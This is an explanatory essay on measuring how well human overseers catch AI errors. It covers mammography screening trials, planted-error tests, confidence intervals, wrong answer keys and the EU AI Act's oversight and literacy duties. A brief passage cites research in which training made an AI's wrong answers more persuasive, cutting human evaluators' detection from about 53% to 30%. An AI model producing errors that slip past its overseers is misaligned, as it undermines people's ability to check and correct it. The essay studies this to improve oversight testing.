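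Interval cancers are the closest thing to a count of what screening missed, but most show no visible cancer on the screening mammogram, even in hindsight. *Breast screening: reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* (2024), also NHS guidance, reports about three interval cancers per 1,000 women screened in England. When reviewers look back at the screening mammograms, about 80% of these cases show no visible cancer, and another 13% show changes so subtle that most readers would have missed them. The remaining 7%, or roughly one for every 5,000 women screened, show a cancer that most readers would have caught.

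The reviewers already know that the woman developed cancer, which can make a faint shadow look obvious. To limit this hindsight bias, at least two people must examine the old mammogram independently before they see the images from the diagnosis. A case counts as a clear miss only if all of them agree that they would have recalled the woman.

The delay is a problem for any audit of people working with AI. English women have routine screening every three years, so by the time the full count of interval cancers from one year's screening is available, a service may have long since replaced its AI system. The audit would then describe how well readers worked with a system they no longer use.

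### Peer review of past readings

Peer review gives results sooner. In the American programme RADPEER, a radiologist who compares a new scan with an older one also rates a colleague's report on the older scan. The review adds little work because the radiologist has to look at both scans anyway.

Peer review programmes find fewer serious disagreements than one would expect. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, puts the everyday rate of errors and discrepancies at 3% to 5% of reports, with much higher rates in many targeted studies. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports that disagreement between radiologists can reach 30% or more in blinded comparisons. It adds that some people attribute the lower rate in peer review to radiologists' reluctance to criticise colleagues.

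Reluctance may not fully explain why reviewers disagree less often in clinics than in studies. Most disagreements concern an abnormality that the original radiologist missed, so they are rarer when more of the scans are normal. If reviewers disagreed about one in five abnormal scans and no normal ones, they would disagree about 10% of cases in a study where half the scans were abnormal, but only 2% in a clinic where a tenth were. Researchers also ask participants to record more kinds of finding than an ordinary report would mention. There is no agreed figure for how much disagreement is normal, so a hospital can't tell from a low rate whether its radiologists make few errors or its reviewers are reluctant to report them.

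A reviewer who has already read the report may also be inclined to accept it. NHS screening services can hide the first reader's decision from the second, and the image-reading guidance cites evidence that this raises sensitivity but lowers specificity somewhat. A person checking an AI's answer usually sees it from the start, like a second reader who can see the first reader's decision.

### A randomised trial of readers and AI together

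The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Screening with AI cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

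Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the women for two years to count interval cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 12% fewer per woman screened. That difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 35% fewer to 18% more). The result still met the trial's main aim of showing that AI-supported screening did not raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more.

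The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Each cancer that screening finds also adds to the total used to calculate sensitivity, so sensitivity can rise substantially even if few women avoid a diagnosis between screenings.

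MASAI gives better evidence about patient outcomes than any reader test, because it measured cancers in real women. But it measured the combined effect of the software, the radiologists and the rule that assigned one or two radiologists to each case, so it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors.

Suppose two screening programmes each find 80 of the 100 cancers among the women they screen. In the first, the AI marks 80 cancers and the radiologists recall exactly those. In the second, the AI marks 70, and the radiologists recall 65 of those and 15 of the 30 that the AI missed. Sensitivity is 80% in both programmes, but the radiologists catch none of the AI's 20 misses in the first and half of its 30 misses in the second. If a software update made the AI worse, the first programme would have no protection, because its radiologists relied on the AI's marks.

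### Testing readers on cases the AI got wrong

A reader test could directly measure how well readers catch AI errors if it included cases the AI is known to have got wrong. The organisers would run the AI on old cases with known outcomes, pick out its mistakes, and mix them with a larger number of cases it got right. Readers would then see each case with the AI's real output, as they would at work. The test would measure how often they recall patients whose cancers the AI missed, how often they clear its false alarms, and how often they overrule it when it is right.

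PERFORMS already has much of the material for a test set of AI errors. At the recommended threshold, the AI that Taib and colleagues tested failed to recall 36 breasts with cancer and wrongly recalled 111 without. Hundreds of people have read each set unaided, so the organisers know how hard the cases are. For example, 91% of readers found the cancer that the AI had scored 7. If only 60% of similar readers found it with the AI's marks on the screen, the marks would probably be causing many of them to miss it. The organisers would have to update the set whenever the AI changed, as with a library of seeded errors.

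PERFORMS and BREAST were built to test unaided reading, but several research teams have tried parts of this design. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that looks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The AI had wrongly flagged harmless features on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. This is more encouraging than the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. However, 30 readings per group are too few to show that wrong flags don't mislead experts.

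In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in a roughly similar share of its false alarms. The exact share is unclear because the study reports that readers followed 76% of false alarms and did not follow 30%, which can't both be right. AI assistance still raised the readers' AUC from 0.689 to 0.900. The low unaided AUC suggests that readers would have got many of the cases the AI missed wrong on their own, so the 70% doesn't measure how often the AI misled them.

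A test also has to count every AI error, including those that nobody noticed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children with osteogenesis imperfecta* (2025) examined 86 instances in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and found that the radiologists were right in 76. Their disagreement as a group was therefore usually justified, but the analysis excluded the AI errors that most of them accepted.

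People may treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers assessed cases after either a human or an AI had read them. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Second readers may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Their corrections did not make up for the AI's additional false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

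The result can also depend on which decision the test scores. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* (2026), trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk, then graded each image and chose what to do next. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their grades. But in 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they changed their choice of care to follow the AI, an error that a test scoring only the grades would have missed.

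## What a test score does and does not show

Airport screeners, smear readers and mammogram readers who did well in tests also tended to do better at work, but the link was often too weak to predict much about one person's work. Suppose a benefits agency gives a referee 20 wrong drafts mixed with correct ones, and the referee rejects 16 of the wrong ones. The agency can expect the referee to catch about 80% of the errors in next year's appeals only if 20 errors are a large enough sample, they resemble the errors the AI makes in practice, the referee worked as usual during the test, the answer key was right, and neither the referee nor the AI has changed much since.

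### How many errors a test needs

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true detection rates that fit a test result reasonably well. A method that suits short tests is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors caught, n is the number of errors in the test, and z is 1.96. For 16 catches out of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the referee might miss anywhere from about two errors in five to fewer than one in ten. For 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. Using five times as many errors narrows the interval by a little more than half.

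The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n], can mislead badly here. If someone catches 20 out of 20 errors, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates and found that even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Their paper is about tests of language models, but the same arithmetic applies to a referee's hits and misses.

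An agency may instead want to show that a referee meets a minimum standard. To show a detection rate above 90% with 95% confidence, the referee has to catch 29 errors in a row. Someone whose true rate was exactly 90% would do that 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), and would catch 28 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. If the agency allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors. Good referees will often fail the 29-error test, because someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Failing it doesn't show that a referee's true rate is below 90%.

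### Scoring a team or a person

Pooled results are enough for decisions about a whole office, such as whether to keep the AI tool or allow more time per draft. Decisions about one person, such as whether a new referee may sign rulings alone, require individual scores. Individual scores also matter because an average can hide a referee who misses most errors. If nine referees catch 90% of errors and a tenth catches 10%, the office's rate is a respectable 82%, but claimants whose appeals go to the tenth have almost no protection against AI errors.

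Even a short test can identify someone that weak, since two catches out of 20 give an interval of 3% to 30%. But it can't rank ordinary colleagues, which is why the European airport needed hundreds of planted images per screener. If 40 referees all had a true rate of 80% and each reviewed 20 errors, one or two of them would probably catch 12 or fewer by bad luck alone. A low scorer should therefore get a second test before a manager does anything drastic.

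Pooled responses also contain less information than their number suggests, because responses to the same draft, or from the same person, tend to be alike. A standard approximation for the number of independent responses they are worth is:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In this formula, m is the number of responses in each group and ρ is the correlation between two responses in the same group. Suppose 40 referees all review the same five wrong drafts. That gives 200 responses in five groups of 40. If ρ is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 23 independent responses. If each referee instead reviews five drafts that no one else reviews, each referee's five responses form a group, and the 200 responses are equivalent to about 111 independent ones at the same ρ. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouping did not make the intervals reliable in small samples, and they favour Bayesian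 methods for such data.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Adding test cases doesn't help if their errors are unlike real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models review code for 42 hardware designs, and compared real bugs, written by other models, with bugs planted in the same designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, such as a comparison sign, whereas a real one sits in code that a model generated to look right. People might not show the same threefold difference, but few comparisons are as well controlled, since both kinds of bug were tested in the same designs.

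Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the CriticGPT paper, reports that inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in its collection. One reason is that a person had already caught every natural bug once. Another is that the researchers asked contractors to write bugs that an AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts.

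*Precise Debugging Benchmark* found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones, but two errors can look equally natural and still differ in how easy they are to notice or repair. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 programming students who used an AI to write code. The software replaced correct programs with versions containing a small bug and showed students the faulty programs unchanged. Students repaired the injected bugs by editing the code directly more often than they did the natural ones, and more often succeeded at the next attempt. An injected bug leaves the code around it correct, whereas a wrong benefits ruling may rest on a misunderstanding that runs through the whole draft.

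The mix of errors matters as much as their realism. Take an invented referee who catches 95% of misquoted dates and 45% of omitted documents, and two tests with 200 errors each:

| | Misquoted dates caught | Omitted documents caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with mostly dates | 171 of 180 | 9 of 20 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Test with mostly omissions | 19 of 20 | 81 of 180 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

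Real differences between error categories may be smaller. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI that assesses teaching videos and caught 51% of the planted false positives and 40% of the planted false negatives. Severity also affects how many errors are caught. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly all the AI systems tested caught more of the blatant errors planted in scientific papers than of the subtle ones.

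An auditor should therefore report a rate for each category and weight the rates by how often each kind of error occurs in real work. Nobody knows those frequencies. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, considers estimating them from the detection rates, much as the seeding formula estimates how many errors reviewers have missed. But the method fails for any kind of error that reviewers never catch, because there is no count of found errors to multiply.

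AI reviewers can all miss the same errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak could count the seven that every reviewer missed only because the errors were planted. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

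Every planted error comes from a failure that somebody has already seen or imagined, so a high score is weak evidence that reviewers can catch new kinds of error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that AI-written research is likely to contain mistakes that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify, but does not measure this. If the prediction is right, an error library built from past human mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch errors in AI work.

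### When a score expires

An overseer learns where a particular system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI's advice on elderly patients is reliable. An update makes the AI 3% better but adds new errors on some elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the advice, so decisions can get worse even though the AI has improved. A test before the update might have correctly shown that the doctor knew when to overrule the system, but that result would be about a version no longer in use.

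Errors can also become more persuasive, as they did after the training in Wen and colleagues' experiments. In a second version of their reading test, the evaluators' detection rate fell from about 53% to 30%.

An agency may not know that the model has changed. Litvak recorded the date of each run because providers update several of the models without renaming them and the commercial review tools don't show a version number. A test report on overseers also needs the date of each run, or nobody can tell later which system the score refers to.

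Overseers' skills may also fade, and a new hire has no score. Langer and colleagues point out that deciding whether to retest after every system update or staff change makes oversight harder to test. To save effort, experts could first check a sample of the new version's output, then write new test cases if they find unfamiliar errors. But if an update introduces an error that affects one draft in 200, a sample of 100 drafts has a 61% chance of containing no example of it.

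### Behaviour during the test

The easiest way to do well on an error-detection test is to reject more drafts. During a test month, the overseer in the earlier example could raise their detection rate from 60% to 90% by letting their false-alarm rate rise from 10% to 40%, with d′ unchanged at 1.53. Comparing false-alarm rates between the test month and an ordinary month would reveal the change, so it is worth paying an expert to recheck some rejected drafts.

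Asking overseers to name the error also removes credit for lucky rejections. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Mahmud tested, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

Some overseers will try to work out which drafts are tests. McAleese and colleagues checked their planted bugs by training AI models to tell altered code from untouched code. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did better. An auditor could run a similar check with current models before an audit, because if a model can pick out the seeded drafts, an overseer with access to it can too.

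Colleagues may also share answers. An auditor can check for this by making a corrected copy of each seeded draft and sending the two versions to different people. Someone who has heard that the warehouse worker's case contains a planted error will reject the corrected version too. Another sign of sharing is a detection rate that rises for drafts already in circulation but stays the same for new ones.

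Controls don't expose every kind of gaming. An overseer who recognises inserted drafts and reviews them with unusual care will reject the wrong ones, pass the corrected ones, and get an excellent d′. Review times may reveal this, for instance if the overseer spends 15 minutes on inserted drafts and four on the rest. Blind samples like Houston's make recognition less likely. A test can also underestimate an overseer's usual performance, since the radiologists in the "laboratory effect" study did worse in the test than in the clinic.

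### When the answer key is wrong

Testers also make mistakes, and a wrong answer key can make an overseer's correct decision look like a missed error. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished physics problems, with solutions supplied by specialists. They at first marked several correct answers wrong for the best agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions to those problems. The agent's final score was 49 out of 50. If someone had used the original key to test human overseers, a physicist who rightly approved those answers would have appeared to miss several errors.

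Faulty answer keys are common in difficult subjects. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 supposed errors by an AI model on six sets of test questions. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because it was in a different algebraic form. Only 19 were real errors by the model. The proportion of real errors is so low partly because, for four of the six sets, the physicists examined only questions that the model had apparently failed every time, and such questions are more likely to be defective.

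When errors are rare, a few mistakes in the answer key can make an overseer's measured detection rate much lower than the true one. Suppose an agency tests a perfect overseer on 1,000 old drafts, of which 50 are wrong. The key marks those 50 as wrong, but also ten correct drafts, so it is 99% accurate. The overseer rejects the 50 bad drafts, approves everything else, and gets a detection rate of 50 out of 60, or 83%.

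Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the tester knows what they changed. But the change may be harmless. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy designs that worked properly and had failed their automated check only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had seemed to miss.

An expert has to look at each item that everybody fails before anyone removes it. In Mahmud's data, the one design that all 12 reviewers still got wrong had a mismatch between its specification and its reference solution, but Litvak's seven omissions may be the errors that a journal most needs its reviewers to catch. The expert should also recheck some of the items that overseers apparently got right, because an overseer who shares a misunderstanding with whoever wrote the answer key will get credit for it, and rechecking only the failures can raise scores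 but not lower them.

### Errors that nobody available can recognise

Some work is too hard for any available overseer to check. A typical problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection of 50 physics problems would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and they doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. A physicist from a neighbouring field with an hour could check the units and look for obvious mistakes, but would probably approve a wrong answer that looked plausible. Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight may be impossible in some situations.

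Testing can reveal that overseers miss errors, as long as the correct answers come from a source other than the overseers' own judgement, such as a computer-checked proof, a much longer investigation or the eventual outcome. A low score would then be a useful warning that the organisation needs another safeguard. The greater danger is that testers have no such source and use easier cases that experts can settle. Overseers may do very well on those, but their scores won't show how they would do on the cases the testers left out.

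Organisations increasingly give overseers an AI assistant for difficult checks, and the test then measures the person and the assistant together. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rating. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority view of the human raters.

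The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help from the AI. Raters relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence helped them without causing overreliance, and when the raters handled the low-confidence sentences and the AI handled the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. A score for a person working with an assistant can therefore become outdated even if the software stays the same.

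To find out what the overseer contributes, a tester has to score the overseer alone, the assistant alone, and the two together on the same errors. If the assistant catches 80% by itself and the pair also catches 80%, the overseer may be adding nothing. The test also needs errors that the assistant misses, because otherwise an overseer who just copies the assistant's verdicts will appear skilled.

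### The person and the whole arrangement

A test that gives overseers a quiet room, a complete case file and ten minutes per draft measures how well they can catch errors under good conditions. The score is a poor guide to how many errors they will catch at work with 60 drafts in the queue. An overseer who catches 80% of errors on the test may catch very few with 20 seconds per case, because that isn't long enough to open the file.

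To test the whole arrangement, an auditor puts wrong drafts into the ordinary queue, with the usual screen, workload and deadlines, and follows each one to the end. In a hypothetical test of 100 wrong drafts, the screen shows the document that exposes the error in 90 cases, and the referee notices the error in 72 of those. The referee rejects 54 of the 72 and lets the others through because rejected drafts count against a monthly target. Nine of the rejections sit in a supervisor's inbox until after the ruling has gone out, so 45 errors are corrected in time. The referee notices 80% of the errors that the screen makes visible, but the arrangement stops 45% of all the errors.

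Adding a second overseer may not fix a weak arrangement. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffuse responsibility, since each overseer could leave the check to the other. Testing the two separately would not reveal this risk.

The result for the arrangement is the one that matters to claimants, but a bad result doesn't show who is at fault. In the imagined case, a manager who saw only the 45% might send the referee on a course, although the screen, the target and the supervisor's inbox together account for more of the failures than the referee's eyesight. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations.

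Finding the cause of a low score takes further tests that change one condition at a time. If the same referee catches far more errors in comparable drafts when given ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, the time limit is the likely problem. If all the referees miss the same omission, the fault may lie with the screen, their shared training or the answer key. One referee may also do much worse than colleagues who work under the same conditions and review equally hard drafts. If this happens in enough cases to rule out bad luck, the agency has reason to look at that referee's skills and to check whether they were covering two people's queues that month.

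## What the EU AI Act requires, and whether documents can satisfy it

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it professionally. If a software company sells a European benefits agency a tool that drafts rulings, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Article 4 deals with the AI literacy of both parties' staff, whatever AI they use, while Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. Article 14 governs how the company builds the tool, and Article 26 governs, among other things, whom the agency assigns to check the drafts.

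The agency can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a referee sign every ruling. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, and a human reviewer doesn't change that. The law firm Arthur Cox draws this point from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

### Article 4 and staff literacy

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording, quoted in Whittaker's *AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take steps "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. AI literacy here means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks.

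The European Commission explained in *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, that this duty doesn't require organisations to measure employees' knowledge or obtain certificates, and that they can keep an internal record of training. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also says that measurement isn't required. But the Commission warned that telling staff to read a system's instructions for use might not be enough, and that anyone serving as the human check needs skills suited to the particular system. It also thought a penalty was more likely if there was proof that a lack of training had led to an incident.

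Still, the word "ensure" left room for argument. If an agency sent its referees on a course and they learned nothing, it had arguably not ensured a sufficient level of AI literacy, and poor test results would have supported a complaint.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of that argument. Since it came into force on 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect, so a single generic video might fall short.

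The European Parliament and Council give their reasons in recital 8, part of the explanatory preamble. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The lawmakers also say that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal duties and possible penalties. The recital contains no figures for the burden, and nothing in it suggests that lawmakers had found courses ineffective or knowledge impossible to measure.

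Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed removing companies' obligation to improve AI literacy. The Commission and national governments would have encouraged companies to do so instead. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty on companies and required governments and the Commission to support companies' efforts. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

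The think tank interface argues that what workers need to know depends on their role, and that there has to be a way to measure it. It finds no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, achieves what Article 4 requires. This is a good argument for testing staff, and the trials with AI-trained physicians support it. But it is weak as a reading of current law, because lawmakers considered a guaranteed level of literacy and expressly rejected it.

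### What Article 14 requires of providers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 14. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

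The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output
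- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For the benefits tool, this might mean showing the case file beside the draft, marking the documents that the tool didn't read, and letting the referee reject the draft without a supervisor's permission. "Enabled" sets a modest standard, because a provider can put a referee in a position to notice a missing doctor's letter but can't make sure that the referee notices it. One missed error therefore doesn't show that the provider broke the rule.

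Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it would be disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely uses.

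A second officer adds more protection when the two checks are more independent. If each officer independently catches 60% of false matches, the pair will catch 84%, but if the second officer just confirms the first one's decision, the pair will catch 60%. Article 12 requires the system's logs to be able to identify who verified a match, so an inspector would find two names in either case.

### Whom the deployer must assign

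Article 26(2), which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the official text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers may organise their own staff and resources as they choose to implement the provider's oversight measures. They must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

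Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but it needn't include any measure of how well that oversight works.

### When the duties apply

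Articles 14 and 26 don't bind anyone yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 4, original wording | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4, current wording | 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
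| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without coming under Article 26, although a tool that changes as often as many AI systems do may well meet that condition. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, so the benefits agency couldn't keep an old tool outside the rules after that date.

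Regulated products may also get lighter duties. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and can then limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14. It can't limit the deployer's duties in Article 26 this way, so a hospital might still need competent overseers for an AI device even if the manufacturer's oversight duties came mainly from medical device law.

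### The argument that documents are enough

Suppose the provider of the benefits tool has a technical file that describes a reject button, a warning about automation bias and a set of training slides. The agency has a certificate for each referee. Nobody has ever measured whether a referee catches a wrong draft. The two parties' lawyers could argue that they comply with the Act, using four premises:

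1. Article 14 regulates the design of systems. A provider meets it by building the right features, and a description of those features shows that they exist.
2. Article 14 sets no detection rate. Lawmakers knew how to demand a metric, because Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They demanded nothing similar for overseers.
3. Most providers assess themselves. Among the systems that the Act lists by use, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor. For the rest, the provider follows a procedure in Annex VI, which consists largely of checking its own quality management system and technical documentation.
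4. A system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, benefits from a presumption of conformity with the requirements that the standard covers.

Article 11 also supports the lawyers. It requires the provider to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, so the Act treats documents as the normal way to prove it.

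All four premises are broadly correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the Act also contains requirements that providers and deployers can't show they have met by describing features.

### Designing for a result

Article 14 regulates a system's design by requiring a result, which is that people can oversee the system effectively. A rule that fire doors must open easily from the inside also regulates design, and a drawing of a door doesn't show that anyone can open it. If typical referees using the tool's screen nearly always fail to notice omitted documents, people can't oversee the system effectively in that respect, even if the system has every feature described in the provider's file.

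Article 14 doesn't specify how much time or skill to assume, so the provider could argue that "can be" refers to what is possible, and that a diligent referee with an hour for each draft might catch the omissions. Article 9, on risk management, narrows the choice. When reducing risks from the use of a system, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training to expect from the deployer, and the context in which people will presumably use the system. A provider that advertises ten-minute reviews would struggle to defend a design that works only with an hour. This is an interpretation, since neither article mentions review times, but it fits both.

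### A standard without a number

The lack of a required detection rate is weak evidence that providers can skip testing their overseers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, also without giving a number, yet a provider could hardly show that its system was accurate without measuring it. Likewise, a provider could hardly show that people can oversee its system "effectively", as Article 14 requires, without measuring how well they do so. Oversight must also aim to prevent or minimise risk, and a provider that doesn't know whether people catch any errors has little basis for claiming that its measures do this.

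The difference between the two articles still supports the lawyers' view, because providers must publish accuracy figures but not oversight figures. "Aim" is also a weaker word than "achieve". Langer and colleagues see the lack of a clear standard for effective oversight as an obstacle to testing compliance. A regulator would probably find it hard to penalise a provider whose trial participants caught 70% of errors, even if the regulator would have preferred 80%. A provider whose participants caught 5%, or one that had never run a trial, would be in a much weaker position.

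### Testing before sale

A provider that assesses its own system must judge it against the same requirements as an outside assessor would. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems to ensure that they comply with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight. Providers must finish this testing before the system goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand.

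Annex IV requires the technical file to contain signed and dated test reports and the metrics the provider used to measure compliance with the section's requirements. A provider that relies on documents alone would therefore need documents that report test results. For the benefits tool, the provider might recruit people with a referee's usual background, give them a mix of correct and wrong drafts, and set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate before the trial began.

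Article 9 requires the provider to test the system but doesn't mention people. A provider could test whether the reject button works and whether the warning appears, then claim to have tested its oversight measures. That might be enough on a narrow reading. The better reading is that the tests must involve people, because Article 14 concerns what people can do with the system, and testing a button doesn't show whether anyone knows when to press it. No court has chosen between these readings, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet.

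### The limits of a presumption

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but only for the requirements the standard covers, and only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. No harmonised standard covers human oversight yet. Evidence can also overturn the presumption. If an authority found that people using the tool missed nearly every error, the provider couldn't answer by citing the standard alone.

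A future standard might require tests with people. Providers would then have to run those tests to benefit from the presumption.

### Competence and the person

Article 26(2) is the hardest provision to reconcile with the argument that documents are enough. It applies to the people whom the deployer assigns to oversight, and it lists competence and training separately. If completing a course were enough, the word "competence" would add nothing. A training certificate is at most evidence that a particular referee can recognise a wrong draft.

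The provider's trial also can't show whether the agency's own referees are suitable, because it would involve other people, who might have more time or know benefits law better. A good result would show only that suitable people can oversee the tool, so the agency still has to assess its own referees.

This reading has two limits. Article 26 doesn't explicitly require testing, and an agency might judge competence from supervised work, professional qualifications or a review of past decisions. The Commission's questions and answers on Article 4 also describe Article 26 as a duty to ensure that staff are sufficiently trained, which ties competence to training much more closely than the article's wording does. But those answers mainly concern Article 4, and they can't change the wording of the Act.

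Since July 2026, Article 96 has required the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 as well as on Articles 8 to 15 and 25. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk and leave compliance to later documents. In Spain, AESIA (2025) has issued interim recommendations on human oversight, which it plans to update as the standards and the Commission's guidelines develop.

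### Automation bias as a legal term

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and legal scholars have called the Act's recognition of human fallibility vague. The article doesn't require anyone to show that overseers resist the bias, and the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that people can be aware of a tendency without being able to correct it.

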